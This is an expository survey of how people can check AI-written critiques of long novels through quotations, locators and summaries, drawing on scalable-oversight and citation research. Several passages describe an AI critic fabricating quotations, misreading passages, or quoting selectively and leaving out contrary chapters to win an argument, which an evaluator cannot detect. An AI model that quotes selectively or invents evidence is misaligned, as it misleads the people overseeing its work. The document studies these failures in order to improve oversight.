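# Spot-checking AI critiques of long stories through quoted passages

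## What is a quote-backed critique, and why use one for a novel?

A quote-backed critique is a written judgement of a text that backs each criticism with an exact quotation, a pointer to a chapter or paragraph, or a summary of what happens over a longer stretch. Literary scholars have long argued this way, and large language models can now write such critiques of stories. The critic is the AI model that writes the critique, and the evaluator is the person who has to judge the story, usually without reading all of it.

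An evaluator who doubts a critic's account of a short story can read the story. Reading a novel takes a working day, so the evaluator spot-checks the critique instead, by looking up a few of the critic's claims and deciding from those how far to trust the rest.

### The cost of reading the whole book

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) pooled 190 studies and estimated that adults read English fiction silently at 260 words a minute on average, with most people between 200 and 320. At that average speed, a 120,000-word novel takes about 7.7 hours. People who read for work seem to need longer. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021), labelers paid to write and rate training examples took over 12 hours on average to read a full book, and another hour to summarise it. Some of those books were probably longer than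 120,000 words, and having to write about a book afterwards may also slow a reader down.

Twelve hours is tolerable for one manuscript but impractical for training a model to write novels, because the usual method, reinforcement learning, requires a score for each of the model's many attempts. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a small model to write 1,000-word stories and needed on the order of 100,000 graded stories to get the full improvement. A stronger AI model graded them in place of a human expert. A person reading at Brysbaert's average speed would need about 6,400 hours to read that many short stories, or a little over three working years of 2,000 hours. Reading 100,000 novels would take about 770,000 hours, or about 385 working years. Ye and Benton also found a way to get around 80% of the improvement with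 up to twenty times fewer expert grades, which could reduce the reading time for novels to about 19 working years. Nobody knows whether a novel-writing model would need the same number of grades, so these figures show only the scale of the problem.

Researchers have mostly found ways around hiring people to annotate book-length stories. In *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) judged it impractical to pay people to annotate stories of more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Instead, they used 340,000 reader reviews of 600 new novels from the review site Goodreads. This method needs published books that people have chosen to review, so it can't evaluate a draft that a model has just written.

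*POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to score stories on 16 main aspects of quality and two catch-all ones, with textual evidence. The judging cost about $60 per training run. But the training stories were at most 4,000 words long, and the longest test prompts asked for 12,000 words, a tenth of the length of the novel considered here. The scores also went straight into training, without a human evaluator reviewing them first.

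### The fantasy author task

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed using AI to help a person judge a novel before models could do it. In its thought experiment, the "fantasy author task", a user wants to train an AI agent to write a fantasy novel. Without help, the user would have to read and assess each attempt in full to reward the good ones. A second agent therefore summarises the plot and character development, checks spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. The user scores the novel using this material, and those scores train the first agent.

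The user trains the assistant on its smaller jobs by the same method, so Leike and colleagues call the scheme recursive reward modeling. A reward model learns to predict the user's scores. Each job concerns one aspect of the book and requires writing far less text than a novel. Most educated people could do these jobs.

The scheme assumes that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues concede that this fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where there is hardly any output to inspect. They add that the assumption holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. A bare verdict on a novel has the same problem as a bare yes or no. An evaluator who receives only "4 out of 10" has to read the book to test it, but one who also receives the reasons can test those. This is the best argument for a quote-backed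 critique, although Leike and colleagues do not include quotations in their list of kinds of help. Their user would have to trust the plot summary or open the novel.

The task is an instance of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI work that people cannot fully evaluate unaided. Definitions differ on why they cannot. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) discusses this definition alongside an older one by Amodei and colleagues (2016), which is about making good use of limited human oversight.

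A novel falls mainly under the older definition, because the evaluator is able to judge the book and lacks only the time. Ye and Benton also distinguish this situation from work too difficult for any human to judge. The evaluator can usually settle a dispute about the plot by reading the right pages, but finding those pages is hard.

Wu and colleagues came closest to trying the fantasy author task on real books, though with summaries in place of critiques. Their model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. Labelers who had not read the book rated each summary against the text it summarised. Rating one summary took less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book. A person who doubted an isolated fact in the final summary could often trace it back through the earlier summaries to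 the original passage. On shorter texts, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) notes no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

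### Claim, evidence and verdict

AI feedback on fiction tends to be poor when the model isn't required to give evidence. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) cites earlier findings that language models often miss the most serious problem in a piece of writing, invent strengths and errors, and leave out specific references to the text. In one example from the paper, a five-sentence story describes a couple who find a stray dog, advertise for its owner, never find one and keep the dog. A model objected that it was unclear why they would advertise if they ultimately decided to keep the dog. The last sentence of the story answers this objection, as any reader can see in ten seconds. If the advertisement were in chapter 12 of a novel and the decision in chapter 38, an evaluator would have no quick way to tell. The average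 story length in the paper's three collections ranges from 62 to 735 words, so the paper gives no rate of such errors for novels.

A quote-backed critique has a verdict, such as a score or a recommendation, and a set of claims meant to justify it. Each claim is one checkable statement. "The trial that the whole book leads up to takes two pages" is a much better claim than "the ending feels rushed", because an evaluator can turn to the trial and count the pages. Each claim comes with one or more kinds of evidence.

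A quotation gives an evaluator the quickest way to check a critique. A computer can search the book for the exact words (a verbatim check), and the evaluator can judge whether they are relevant to the claim. Judging relevance is harder than it looks. For *RELiC*, Thai, Chang and colleagues (2022) gathered 78,000 quotations from scholarly writing about 79 literary works and examined 200 of them by hand. In 151 cases the scholar used the quotation to support a broader claim about the work, and in 31 to support a retelling of the plot. In one example, a scholar cites Elizabeth's remark in *Pride and Prejudice* that Darcy and his companions are "charmingly grouped" to show that she lumps Darcy in with the snobbish Bingley sisters. The remark is a compliment on its face, and it supports the scholar's claim only if the reader hears the irony.

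Support here means that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. *Literary Evidence Retrieval via Long-Context Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea in a test. It gives a model a whole book and a piece of literary analysis with a quotation removed. The model has to choose at most five consecutive sentences from the book that make the analysis a valid argument.

A locator points to a place in the novel, such as a chapter, a page, a paragraph, or a character position in the file. It proves nothing by itself, but it lets the evaluator find the quoted words and read what comes before and after them. If a 120,000-word novel has 40 chapters of equal length, reading one in full takes about 12 minutes.

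Some claims, such as that a friendship cools over ten chapters, need a summary because no short passage can show them. An evaluator can judge whether the summary, if accurate, would justify the claim. To check its accuracy, the evaluator has to read the chapters it covers or ask the critic for quotations from them.

### The drowned sister

Take an invented novel of 40 chapters. The critic reports a continuity error, an event or detail that contradicts something the story has already established. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) contains a prompt for finding such errors in short stories, which requires the model to supply both the lines that introduce the error and the earlier lines they contradict. A critique of the novel on the same pattern might look like this:

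| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The plot does not hold together. 4 out of 10. |
| Claim | The sister dies in chapter 3 and is alive in chapter 31. |
| Quotation and locator | Chapter 3: "They came up from the river and told him that his sister had drowned." |
| Quotation and locator | Chapter 31: "On the table lay a letter from his sister." |
| Summary | The brother mourns her from chapter 4 to chapter 30. The letter mentions that week's storm. |

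The evidence is all true, but the claim is false because the reader learns in chapter 22 that the sister faked her death, while her brother still believes she died.

The two quoted lines contradict each other only given the ordinary knowledge that drowned people do not write letters. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), a study of plot-hole detection, makes the general point that finding plot holes takes common sense and knowledge of the world as well as a comparison of explicit statements. The critic's claim also depends on the unstated assumption that nothing in the other 38 chapters explains the letter, which two quotations cannot establish.

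Variations on the example show four different ways a critique can fail. Wu and colleagues reported errors similar to each of these in summaries of real, full-length books. Their model dates from 2021, so their cases show that such errors occur at book length but are weak evidence of how often a current model makes them.

Suppose first that chapter 31 contains no letter and the critic made up the line. This is fabrication, a quotation or event that is not in the text. A reader can catch a made-up quotation at once by turning to the cited place in the book or searching for the exact words. An invented event in a summary is harder to catch because there are no exact words to search for. One of Wu and colleagues' labelers, who had read the book, noticed that a summary of a *Hunger Games* prequel included characters who appear only in the main trilogy. Searching the prequel for their names would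 also have revealed the error.

Now suppose that the letter is real but old. The critic took it for a new letter, but the sentence after the quoted one explains that the brother had kept it since before the drowning. This error is a misreading, in which the quoted passage exists but does not mean in context what the critic thinks it means. The quoted line looks convincing alone, but an evaluator who opens chapter 31 and reads one sentence further finds the mistake. Sometimes the evaluator needs more context. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the heroine for her hand, and Wu and colleagues' model, which was given only a short section, summarised this as a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance.

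The critique in the table quotes selectively, using real passages but omitting contrary ones. An evaluator could spend 23 minutes reading all of chapters 3 and 31 and still be convinced that the critic was right. An unusually alert evaluator might notice that chapter 3 contains only hearsay and no body, and look for the sister in the chapters between. The evaluator sees the same two lines whether the critic lost track of chapter 22 or left it out to win the argument. Wu and colleagues' labelers had a similar problem when a summary used an excerpt that misrepresented a character, such as one who was hiding their identity and acting like someone else.

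One could also call this a misreading of chapter 3, in which the critic took a rumour for a fact, and the boundary is blurred. The correction's location matters to an evaluator because a look at the quoted page will reveal a nearby correction, but not one that is nineteen chapters away with nothing pointing to it.

When a critique omits something, the evaluator has no quoted line to look up. The novel's main weakness may be that the sister had no reason to fake her death, or its best part may be chapter 22, and the critique may mention neither. Wu and colleagues describe a summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* that left out his presidency. Any evaluator would notice that because everyone knows he was president, but nobody has that kind of outside knowledge about a new novel. Omissions can do lasting damage when critiques are used to train a model. Leike and colleagues warned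 that the user has to divide the evaluation into parts that together cover everything, since an agent may push any neglected aspect in an arbitrary direction. If the critiques never mention motive, training on them won't teach a model to give its characters motives.

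## How is a criticism tied to an exact place in the text?

Before software can check a critique's quotations and locators, someone has to number the text and set a format for the critique. The methods below come from systems that answer questions about web pages, reports and research papers, so their scores only roughly indicate how well they would work on a novel.

### From book to checked claim

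Software first splits the novel into chapters, paragraphs and sentences and numbers them, so that 31.4.2 means the second sentence of the fourth paragraph of chapter 31. A 120,000-word novel has about 8,000 sentences to number, at an average of 15 words each. The numbers fit only one version of the file. If the author adds a paragraph near the start of chapter 31, every later paragraph number in that chapter is off by one, so the evaluator needs the same copy that the critic read.

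The critic then writes one claim at a time and puts the evidence directly after it. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind that used this layout. GopherCite wrote a claim, the title of a source document and a quotation from that document, with special marks around each part so that software could separate them. Because the claim came first, the model had to find a quotation to fit what it had already written. Menick and colleagues point out that their method does not ensure that the quotation is the reason for the claim. A critic built the same way could write that the ending is weak and only then look for a line to support it.

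Writing claims and citations together can also make the claims worse. In *LongCite*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) used the language model GLM-4 to test several ways of adding citations to answers about long documents. Their citation score, out of 100, combined whether the cited text fully supported each statement with whether each cited passage was relevant.

| Method | Citation score | Correctness, compared with answers without citations |
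|---|---|---|
| Read everything, write answer and citations together | 65 | 95% |
| Read only sentences found by a search, write answer and citations together | 79 | 79% |
| Write the answer, then look for evidence in the whole document | 57 | 100% |
| Write the answer, then search for rough blocks and pick sentences from them | 66 | 100% |

The search-first method gave the best citations, but on summaries of government reports its correctness fell to 44% of the normal level. A critic that has seen only search results from a novel would probably do badly too. The last method looks best for a critique. The critic reads the whole novel and writes its claims, and a second pass finds the passages. Zhang and colleagues let the model report in that second pass that a block contained no relevant information. A critic needs the same option, or it will attach the closest line it can find to a claim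 that has no evidence.

The software then runs a verbatim check, looking for each quotation at its locator. If the words appear only once, elsewhere in the book, the software can correct the locator. If they appear nowhere, it can drop the claim or send it back to the critic.

A claim that fails the check may still be true, because the critic may have miscopied one word of a real line. Dropping every such claim would lose some real faults, so a second attempt is reasonable. Unlimited attempts are risky, since a critic that keeps trying will probably find a real line to attach to a false claim. The evaluator should at least be able to see how many attempts each claim took.

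Claims that pass go to the evaluator, with the quoted words highlighted and the surrounding text on the same screen. How much surrounding text to show is hard to decide, and depends partly on how the critic obtained the quotation.

### Allowing only words from the book

Software can make a language model quote exactly by limiting which tokens it can choose. A language model writes by scoring every possible next token and choosing one with a high score. While GopherCite was writing a quotation, software blocked every token that would not continue an unbroken run of text from the source documents. The model could start and stop quoting at any point in a document, but it could not change the words. Outside quotations, its choice of tokens was not restricted in this way.

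Menick and colleagues also trained the model to quote well, starting with about 5,000 answers that human raters had approved. After this training, the largest version copied its quotations perfectly about 75% of the time, even without the block. They then trained a second model to predict which answers people preferred, and used its scores to train the first model further and to choose the best of several attempts.

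Human raters counted an answer as supported only if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. On 115 short factual questions, they judged the best system's answers both plausible and supported 80% of the time, compared with 83.5% for answers and evidence chosen by people. On 121 questions that called for an explanation, which are closer to literary criticism, the rate was 67%. These results allowed the system up to 64 attempts at each question. On first attempts alone, the same two models scored 50% and 46%. Withholding the lowest-scoring third of the answers raised the results to about 90% and 80%, so an AI critic might also benefit from withholding its weakest claims.

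The raters saw only the quotation and the title of the page it came from. They could not tell whether the next sentence on the page changed the quotation's meaning, so their ratings don't measure how often GopherCite misread its sources.

One comparison in the paper shows that a quotation can be exact and still fail to support the claim. Before any special training, the model's answers with constrained quotations satisfied raters on 21% of the explanation questions. When the model wrote only an answer, and software then picked the source passage with the most similar wording, raters were satisfied on 42%. This doesn't show that matching afterwards is better, because the second method's evidence was always two sentences longer than the answer and the software could choose among eight answers.

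GopherCite could give only one quotation per answer, and Menick and colleagues warned that it might be cherry-picked. They also warned that a quoted source can be wrong about the world. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, GopherCite answered "burn them" and quoted a plot summary of *Fahrenheit 451*. This is mostly not a problem for critiques of fiction, since that answer would be correct in a critique of *Fahrenheit 451*. But characters can be wrong about their own world, like the people who report the sister's drowning.

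Another drawback of constrained quotation is that it can hide a critic's errors from the evaluator. If a critic writes freely and misquotes a line, the quote fails the verbatim check, which alerts the evaluator. Under the constraint, the same critic is likely to produce a real line that has little to do with its claim, and the quote passes. The method also needs direct control over how the model picks its tokens, which the seller of a commercial model may not offer.

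Small models still struggle to copy text accurately. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to reproduce passages from contracts, scientific articles, computer code and random strings. The models' two main errors were replacing a word in the middle of a passage with a plausible wrong one and continuing to copy after the passage should have ended.

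The remedy, CopyGen, measures how much of the model's latest output matches the source. Once the match is long enough, CopyGen may propose the next stretch of source text, which it keeps up to the first doubtful token. This raised the average rate of exact copies by a relative 35% or so. For a critique, copying too far does little harm, since the extra words are also from the book. A wrong word in the middle of a quotation is worse, particularly if it is a name or a "not".

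### Citing sentence numbers

A critic can give sentence numbers instead of copying the text it quotes. In LongCite, the model cites one sentence or a range of sentences by number, and software prints the text. This prevents copying errors, but the model can still give the wrong number.

Models did this moderately well in 2024. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and GLM-4 had average citation scores of 65 to 67, and 47 to 55 on the set with the longest documents, which averaged about 36,000 words or Chinese characters. Smaller models often broke the citation format. After training on 44,600 examples, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 72 overall and 67 on the long documents, and one with 9 billion averaged 69 and 64. These two models could read at most 128,000 tokens, or roughly 96,000 English words, so a 120,000-word novel would not have fitted.

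A wrong number is harder to detect than a wrong word. If the critic means sentence 31.4.2 but writes 31.5.2, the software will print the wrong sentence and report no error, because 31.5.2 is also in the book. One solution is to ask the critic for both the number and the sentence's first few words, and to reject the citation if they don't match. The critic would have to copy text again, but only a few words.

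Choosing the right passage remains difficult even when software does the copying. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) presents a search system that answers questions about research papers using only text copied from them. The team tested it on 100 paper sections in which researchers had highlighted the words that best answered a query. The best model scored 53.6 out of 100 for overlap with the highlighted words, and the best large language model scored 48.7.

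The test had only 20 queries, and the task itself accounts for part of the difficulty. For one query, the annotators kept 2% of one relevant section and 76% of another. Literary claims often leave as much room for choice in how much text to cite. To show that a character is a coward, one critic might cite a single line of dialogue, while another might cite the whole battle.

### Matching what the critic wrote

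The simplest arrangement is to let the critic write quotations freely and search for them afterwards. It works with any model, but someone has to decide what counts as a match. Three rules are common:

| Rule | In the book | In the critique |
|---|---|---|
| Exact: every character must agree | On the table lay a letter from his sister. | "a letter from his sister" |
| Normalised: ignore differences such as capitals, spacing and the shape of quotation marks | On the table lay a letter from his sister. | "A letter from his sister" |
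| Elided: split the quotation at each ellipsis and find the pieces in order | On the table lay a letter from his sister. | "On the table ... a letter from his sister" |

Exact matching is too strict, because a line break in the file or a curly apostrophe can make a faithful quotation fail. Even GopherCite, which blocked wrong words as it quoted, ignored capitalization when it checked quotations during training.

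Normalising too much lets misquotations pass. Suppose the brother asks in chapter 22, "My sister is dead?" If the software ignores all punctuation, it will accept a critique that quotes him as stating, "My sister is dead." The software can safely treat curly and straight apostrophes as the same, but it should not ignore question marks, since one may be the only sign that a character is in doubt.

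Very short quotations will match almost any book. "He said nothing" may occur forty times in a novel, so finding it proves little without a locator. Recski and colleagues dropped passages shorter than 10 characters, and GopherCite's training penalised quotations below a minimum length.

Ellipses cause the most trouble, though they are often harmless. Menick and colleagues used them in the examples they gave their model. One source describes the balance sheet as a financial statement and, two sentences later, reads "This statement best demonstrates the basic accounting equation". The sample quotation joined the two sentences as "The balance sheet ... best demonstrates the basic accounting equation". The meaning survives because "this statement" refers to the balance sheet.

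Suppose chapter 22 contains the sentence "The men who dragged the river were sure that she had not drowned." A critic could quote it as "The men who dragged the river were sure that she had ... drowned." Both pieces appear in the same sentence of the book, in the right order, so the quotation passes even though it reverses the meaning. A limit on the length of the gap wouldn't help, because the critic left out only one word.

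An ellipsis can also make a statement about one character appear to be about another. From "His sister had taken nothing. The cook was the thief", a critic could make "His sister ... was the thief." Requiring both pieces to come from the same sentence would prevent this, but it would also have rejected the balance sheet example. A better remedy for both cases is to show the evaluator the omitted words, which the software can do without another search because it has already found the pieces on either side of the gap.

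Developers can also train a model to quote more. In *Verifiable by Design* (2024), Zhang, Marone and colleagues did this with a method called Quote-Tuning. They had a model write several answers to each question and measured what share of each answer's 25-character strings also appeared in Wikipedia. They then trained the model to prefer answers with a higher share over answers of similar length with a lower one. On questions that people had typed into Google, the share rose from 35% to 55% for Llama 2 7B, a small model released in 2023.

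The quotations came from the model's memory of its training data, which is no use for an unpublished novel. A developer could reward the critic for matching the novel's text instead of Wikipedia, but then any words from the book would earn the reward, even if they had nothing to do with the claim. GopherCite's training was better suited to criticism in this respect, because people judged whether each quotation supported the answer.

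### How much text to cite

A short quotation is quick to read but easy to misunderstand. In the LongCite study, Zhang and colleagues had people and GPT-4o score the same citations. GPT-4o generally gave lower scores, which they attributed to unclear pronouns, such as "he" or "she", in the cited passages. Fiction is full of such pronouns, and an evaluator can't use "She never forgave him" as evidence without knowing who "she" is.

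Citing more text may also help the critic. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models documents divided into numbered blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. The models answered questions and cited blocks as evidence. Because larger blocks contain more text, the researchers compared only statements that cited about the same number of sentences in total.

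Blocks of four or eight sentences were best in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and the smallest available blocks were best in none. For example, when Llama 3.3 70B cited 8 to 15 sentences in total, its citation score was 37 out of 100 with single sentences and 67 with blocks of eight. The correctness of the answers hardly changed with block size. In the same 8-to-15 range, models citing single sentences tended to cite about nine scattered ones per statement, and only 30% to 39% of these were relevant.

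The scoring may exaggerate the benefit of citing blocks instead of single sentences. It counts a block as relevant if any sentence in it is relevant, which favours larger blocks. Wang and colleagues reply that the other half of the score, which measures whether all the cited text together supports the statement, doesn't have this bias and usually falls when blocks become very large. This is good evidence that blocks can be too big, but weaker evidence that single sentences are as bad as the combined score suggests.

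The best block size also depended on the task. For Llama 3.3 70B, blocks of four sentences worked best for questions that linked facts from separate Wikipedia articles, and blocks of sixteen worked best for summaries of government reports. Pointing out a continuity error in a novel resembles the first task, since the evidence is two short passages far apart, while describing a friendship that cools over ten chapters is more like the second. These are only analogies, because none of the tasks was literary criticism and documents averaged about 17,500 words even in the dataset with the longest ones.

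The researchers labeled 200 statements themselves. Their impression was that they often had to read beyond the citation to judge a claim when blocks were one or two sentences long, and that most of the work was finding the relevant part when blocks were sixteen sentences or longer. They did not measure how long people take to check a citation.

At Brysbaert's average reading speed, a 15-word sentence in a novel takes about 3 seconds to read, a paragraph of eight such sentences takes about 28 seconds, and a whole chapter takes 12 minutes. The critic and the evaluator can use different units. The critic can cite a paragraph, and software can highlight the most relevant sentence in it and link to the whole chapter. An evaluator with ten minutes could read about twenty paragraphs in context, or most of one chapter.

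## Are the quotes real, and do they support the criticism?

A quotation can be accurate without proving the claim it accompanies. In the most detailed measurement of this gap, *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well fourteen language models could back up their medical answers with exact quotations. Most of the models quoted accurately, but many of their quotations left part of the claim unproved.

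### From exact quotation to full support

The models answered questions about four American clinical guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. An AI model wrote 222 questions of the kind a nurse might ask. It based each on a particular subsection, so the researchers knew the guidelines contained an answer. A second model picked about four relevant sections per question, and all fourteen models received the same sections. Each model had to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short verbatim quotation to every clinical claim.

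Zhang and colleagues then counted how many claims survived a series of checks. An AI model first identified the sentences that made a checkable claim. Software looked for a citation after each one and searched the cited section for the quoted words, allowing for differences in formatting and for ellipses. Finally, an AI judge read the question, the claim and its quotations, without any surrounding text. It decided whether the quotations supported the whole claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it. These are the results for six of the models, as percentages of each model's claims:

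| Model | Claims | Has a citation | Has an accurate quotation | At least partly supported | Fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6 | 36.3 | 31.8 | 13.2 |

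Many claims from GPT-4.1 mini and two other small models failed the first two checks because the models left out citations or misquoted. The larger models' claims rarely failed before the last check. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but those quotations fully supported only 37.1%.

The judge found some support for nearly all the rest. In one answer, Opus 5 advised telling a patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting from 12 weeks' gestation, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose but did not mention 12 weeks, so a nurse who relied on it could not confirm when the patient should start.

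Details like the 12 weeks caused most of the shortfall. For 401 claims, Opus 5's quotation was real but didn't fully support the claim. Of these, 347 contained something the quotation didn't cover. In another 40, the model made a recommendation sound stronger than it was. The remaining 14 applied a recommendation to too many people or turned an association into a cause. None of the quotations contradicted its claim.

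An extra detail can decide whether a criticism of a novel is right. In the drowned sister example, the quotation from chapter 31 shows that there is a letter, but the criticism depends on when she wrote it. The critic's evidence for the date, a mention of that week's storm, appears only in the critic's summary. A strict judge would call the claim partly supported, but the date is the part an evaluator most needs to check, and the quotation doesn't support it.

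Opus 5 did worse partly because it wrote long sentences, which have more details to prove. More than half of its claims had 35 words or more, and its quotations fully supported 28% of those, compared with 59% of its claims under 25 words. GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported 72% of its longest claims and 81% of its shortest. These rates leave out the few claims with no accurate quotation. With GPT-5.4's mix of claim lengths, Opus 5's overall rate would have been about 45%, so length explains only a small part of the difference. Still, critiques are easier to check when they make one short claim at a time.

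Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that the models had read. Zhang and colleagues gave an AI model those sections and each claim that had an unsupported detail, and asked it to copy out a passage containing the detail. Software discarded any passage that was not in the guidelines. The model found a passage for 316 of Opus 5's 345 such claims. Counting these as supported raises Opus 5's share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%, and the same test raises GPT-5.4's from 75.6% to 92.7%. Opus 5's claims were mostly in the guidelines, but it had quoted too little of the text to support them.

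A similar second search could help with a novel by finding the sentence about the storm and adding it to the critique. But it would miss the faked death in chapter 22 because it looks only for passages that support the claim, so the critique would become more convincing while still being just as wrong.

The wording of the prompt also mattered, which originally asked for a short passage. When the researchers asked instead for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the share of claims with full support rose to 88.2% for GPT-5.4, but only to 54.0% for Opus 5. Quotations became about 27% longer across all the models. The second wording is still better for a critic, since the extra words take an evaluator very little time to read.

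All these rates depend on the AI judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was also one of the fourteen models in the test. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's labels. One agreed with it on 91% of them and the other on 89%. The judge seems to have been slightly too strict. Of 30 claims it rated partly supported, one researcher rated 4 as fully supported and the other rated 5. Neither researcher downgraded any of the 30 claims it passed. If the same proportion held for Opus 5, its true rate would be around 46%, though 30 claims are too few to be sure.

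Two other AI judges also found a large gap between the models. Among claims with an accurate quotation, GPT-5 mini judged 39% of Opus 5's and 76% of GPT-5.4's to be fully supported. Grok 4.3's figures were lower, at 30% and 64%. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Why guidelines are easier to quote than fiction

Zhang and colleagues describe their test as close to a best case, since every question had an answer in the source. Using clinical guidelines as the source also helped, because committees write them so that busy readers can find a recommendation and follow it. One guideline gives the blood pressure goal for all adults in a single sentence, which a model can quote without explaining who is speaking or whether they mean it.

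A sentence in a novel may come from a liar, a fool or a joking narrator. A later chapter can also change its meaning, as chapter 22 does for the drowning. Guidelines have exceptions, but their writers try to put them near the rule, where readers will see them.

The critic's other quotation, about the drowning, is only hearsay, and the critic makes this evidence from the novel sound stronger than it is, much as Opus 5 did with some recommendations. In a medical source, a report like this would usually be good enough.

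A more careful critic could write, "In chapter 3, the brother hears that his sister has drowned." The quotation fully supports this claim, but the claim no longer contradicts the letter. When a critic makes a claim precise enough for the quotation to support it, the supposed fault may turn out not to exist.

Nobody seems to have published a similar count for critiques of novels. Judging by the medical results, a current model can probably quote a novel accurately if its instructions are clear. Those results are much weaker evidence that the quotations will be sufficient, and the 85% from the recovery test is probably too high for fiction.

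### Does a longer text lead to more inventions?

The models in the medical test read a few sections at a time, but a critic has to read a whole novel. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) measured how often models invented answers when given different amounts of text. Software generated the documents from a database, so Roig knew which facts they contained. Some questions were deliberately about things that appeared nowhere in the documents, or about details that a particular document left out, so any specific answer to them was made up.

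The table shows fabrication rates on the trap questions, with each model at its best settings. The word counts are rough equivalents for English prose.

| Length of text | Approximate words | Models tested | Lowest fabrication rate | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 24,000 | 35 | 1.2% | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 96,000 | 26 | 3.2% | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 150,000 | 11 | 10.3% | 0 |

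A 120,000-word novel would fall between the last two rows. The table exaggerates the effect of length because fewer models could read the longer texts. Of the five that stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens, Roig tested only one at 200,000. That model, Qwen3 Next 80B, invented answers to 7.0%, then 8.0%, then 10.3% of the trap questions as the text grew. GLM 4.6 went from 7% to 14% and then to 70%. A few models invented fewer answers at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, but they were among the least accurate overall.

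All 35 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Roig tested no closed models, such as Claude, Gemini or the main GPT models, so the rates are a poor guide to how the strongest current critics would perform. The documents were also unlike fiction. Still, the models differed widely, which is a good reason to test a particular critic on texts as long as a novel, since good results on short stories may not hold at that length.

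The study also showed that a model can be good at finding facts and still invent an answer when a fact is missing. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document but invented answers to 53% of the trap questions. A critic with the same weakness could accurately describe the scene at the river when an evaluator asked about it, then describe the sister's funeral just as confidently even though the book has no such funeral.

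Checking quotes word for word would not catch a funeral that the critic invented in a summary, so evaluators should avoid questions that assume an event takes place. Asking "Is there a funeral, and if so, where?" makes it easier for the critic to answer that there isn't one.

### Mistakes in reviews of scientific papers

A scientific peer review is more like a critique of a novel than a medical answer is, because it mixes facts with opinions and a reader may have to search a long text to check it. *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software could find false statements in a review about the paper being reviewed.

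Lin and colleagues started with human-written reviews for two large AI conferences. They used a language model to alter individual sentences, introducing errors such as a wrong number, a false attribution or an exaggeration. They then removed any alteration that left the meaning unchanged. The full collection covers about 12,000 papers and 38,000 reviews. Because they planted the errors themselves, their results show how hard such errors are to catch, but not how often AI reviewers make them.

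General-purpose models were fairly good at checking one sentence at a time. GPT-5.2 caught 73% of the altered sentences, and 70% of the sentences it flagged had been altered. It did much worse at deciding whether a whole review contained an error. It flagged 89% of the altered reviews, but the published scores imply that it also flagged about 70% of the unaltered ones. Four programs designed to check facts against a source scored 51% or 52% on whole reviews, about the same as random guessing. These results are a strong reason for an automatic checker of critiques to check each claim separately.

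The models also had to name the type of error, and they did best with wrong names and numbers. When they had to read the whole review, several scored close to zero on exaggerations and on statements that changed the meaning by ignoring context. The same is probably true of novels, where software can look up a character's name but has no simple way to detect a misreading.

Training on these examples helped a great deal. A trained version of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, classified 90% of whole reviews correctly. Lin and colleagues also tried it on 1,161 unaltered reviews, in which human annotators had found 20 genuine errors. It caught all 20 but had a false alarm rate of 22%. If that rate refers to whole reviews, there were about 250 false alarms, more than twelve for every real error, so the flagged reviews would be a poor starting point for an evaluator with only an hour.

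Some of the false alarms occurred when a reviewer quoted an exaggerated claim from the paper and the detector attributed the exaggeration to the reviewer. An AI critic of a novel makes the same kind of mistake when it treats a character's claim as something the book establishes.

Lin and colleagues excluded opinions from their test, but a critique of a novel would lose most of its value without them. Software could check that "the trial takes two pages", but the actual criticism is that "two pages are too few". Evidence can support such an opinion, though someone has to judge how well.

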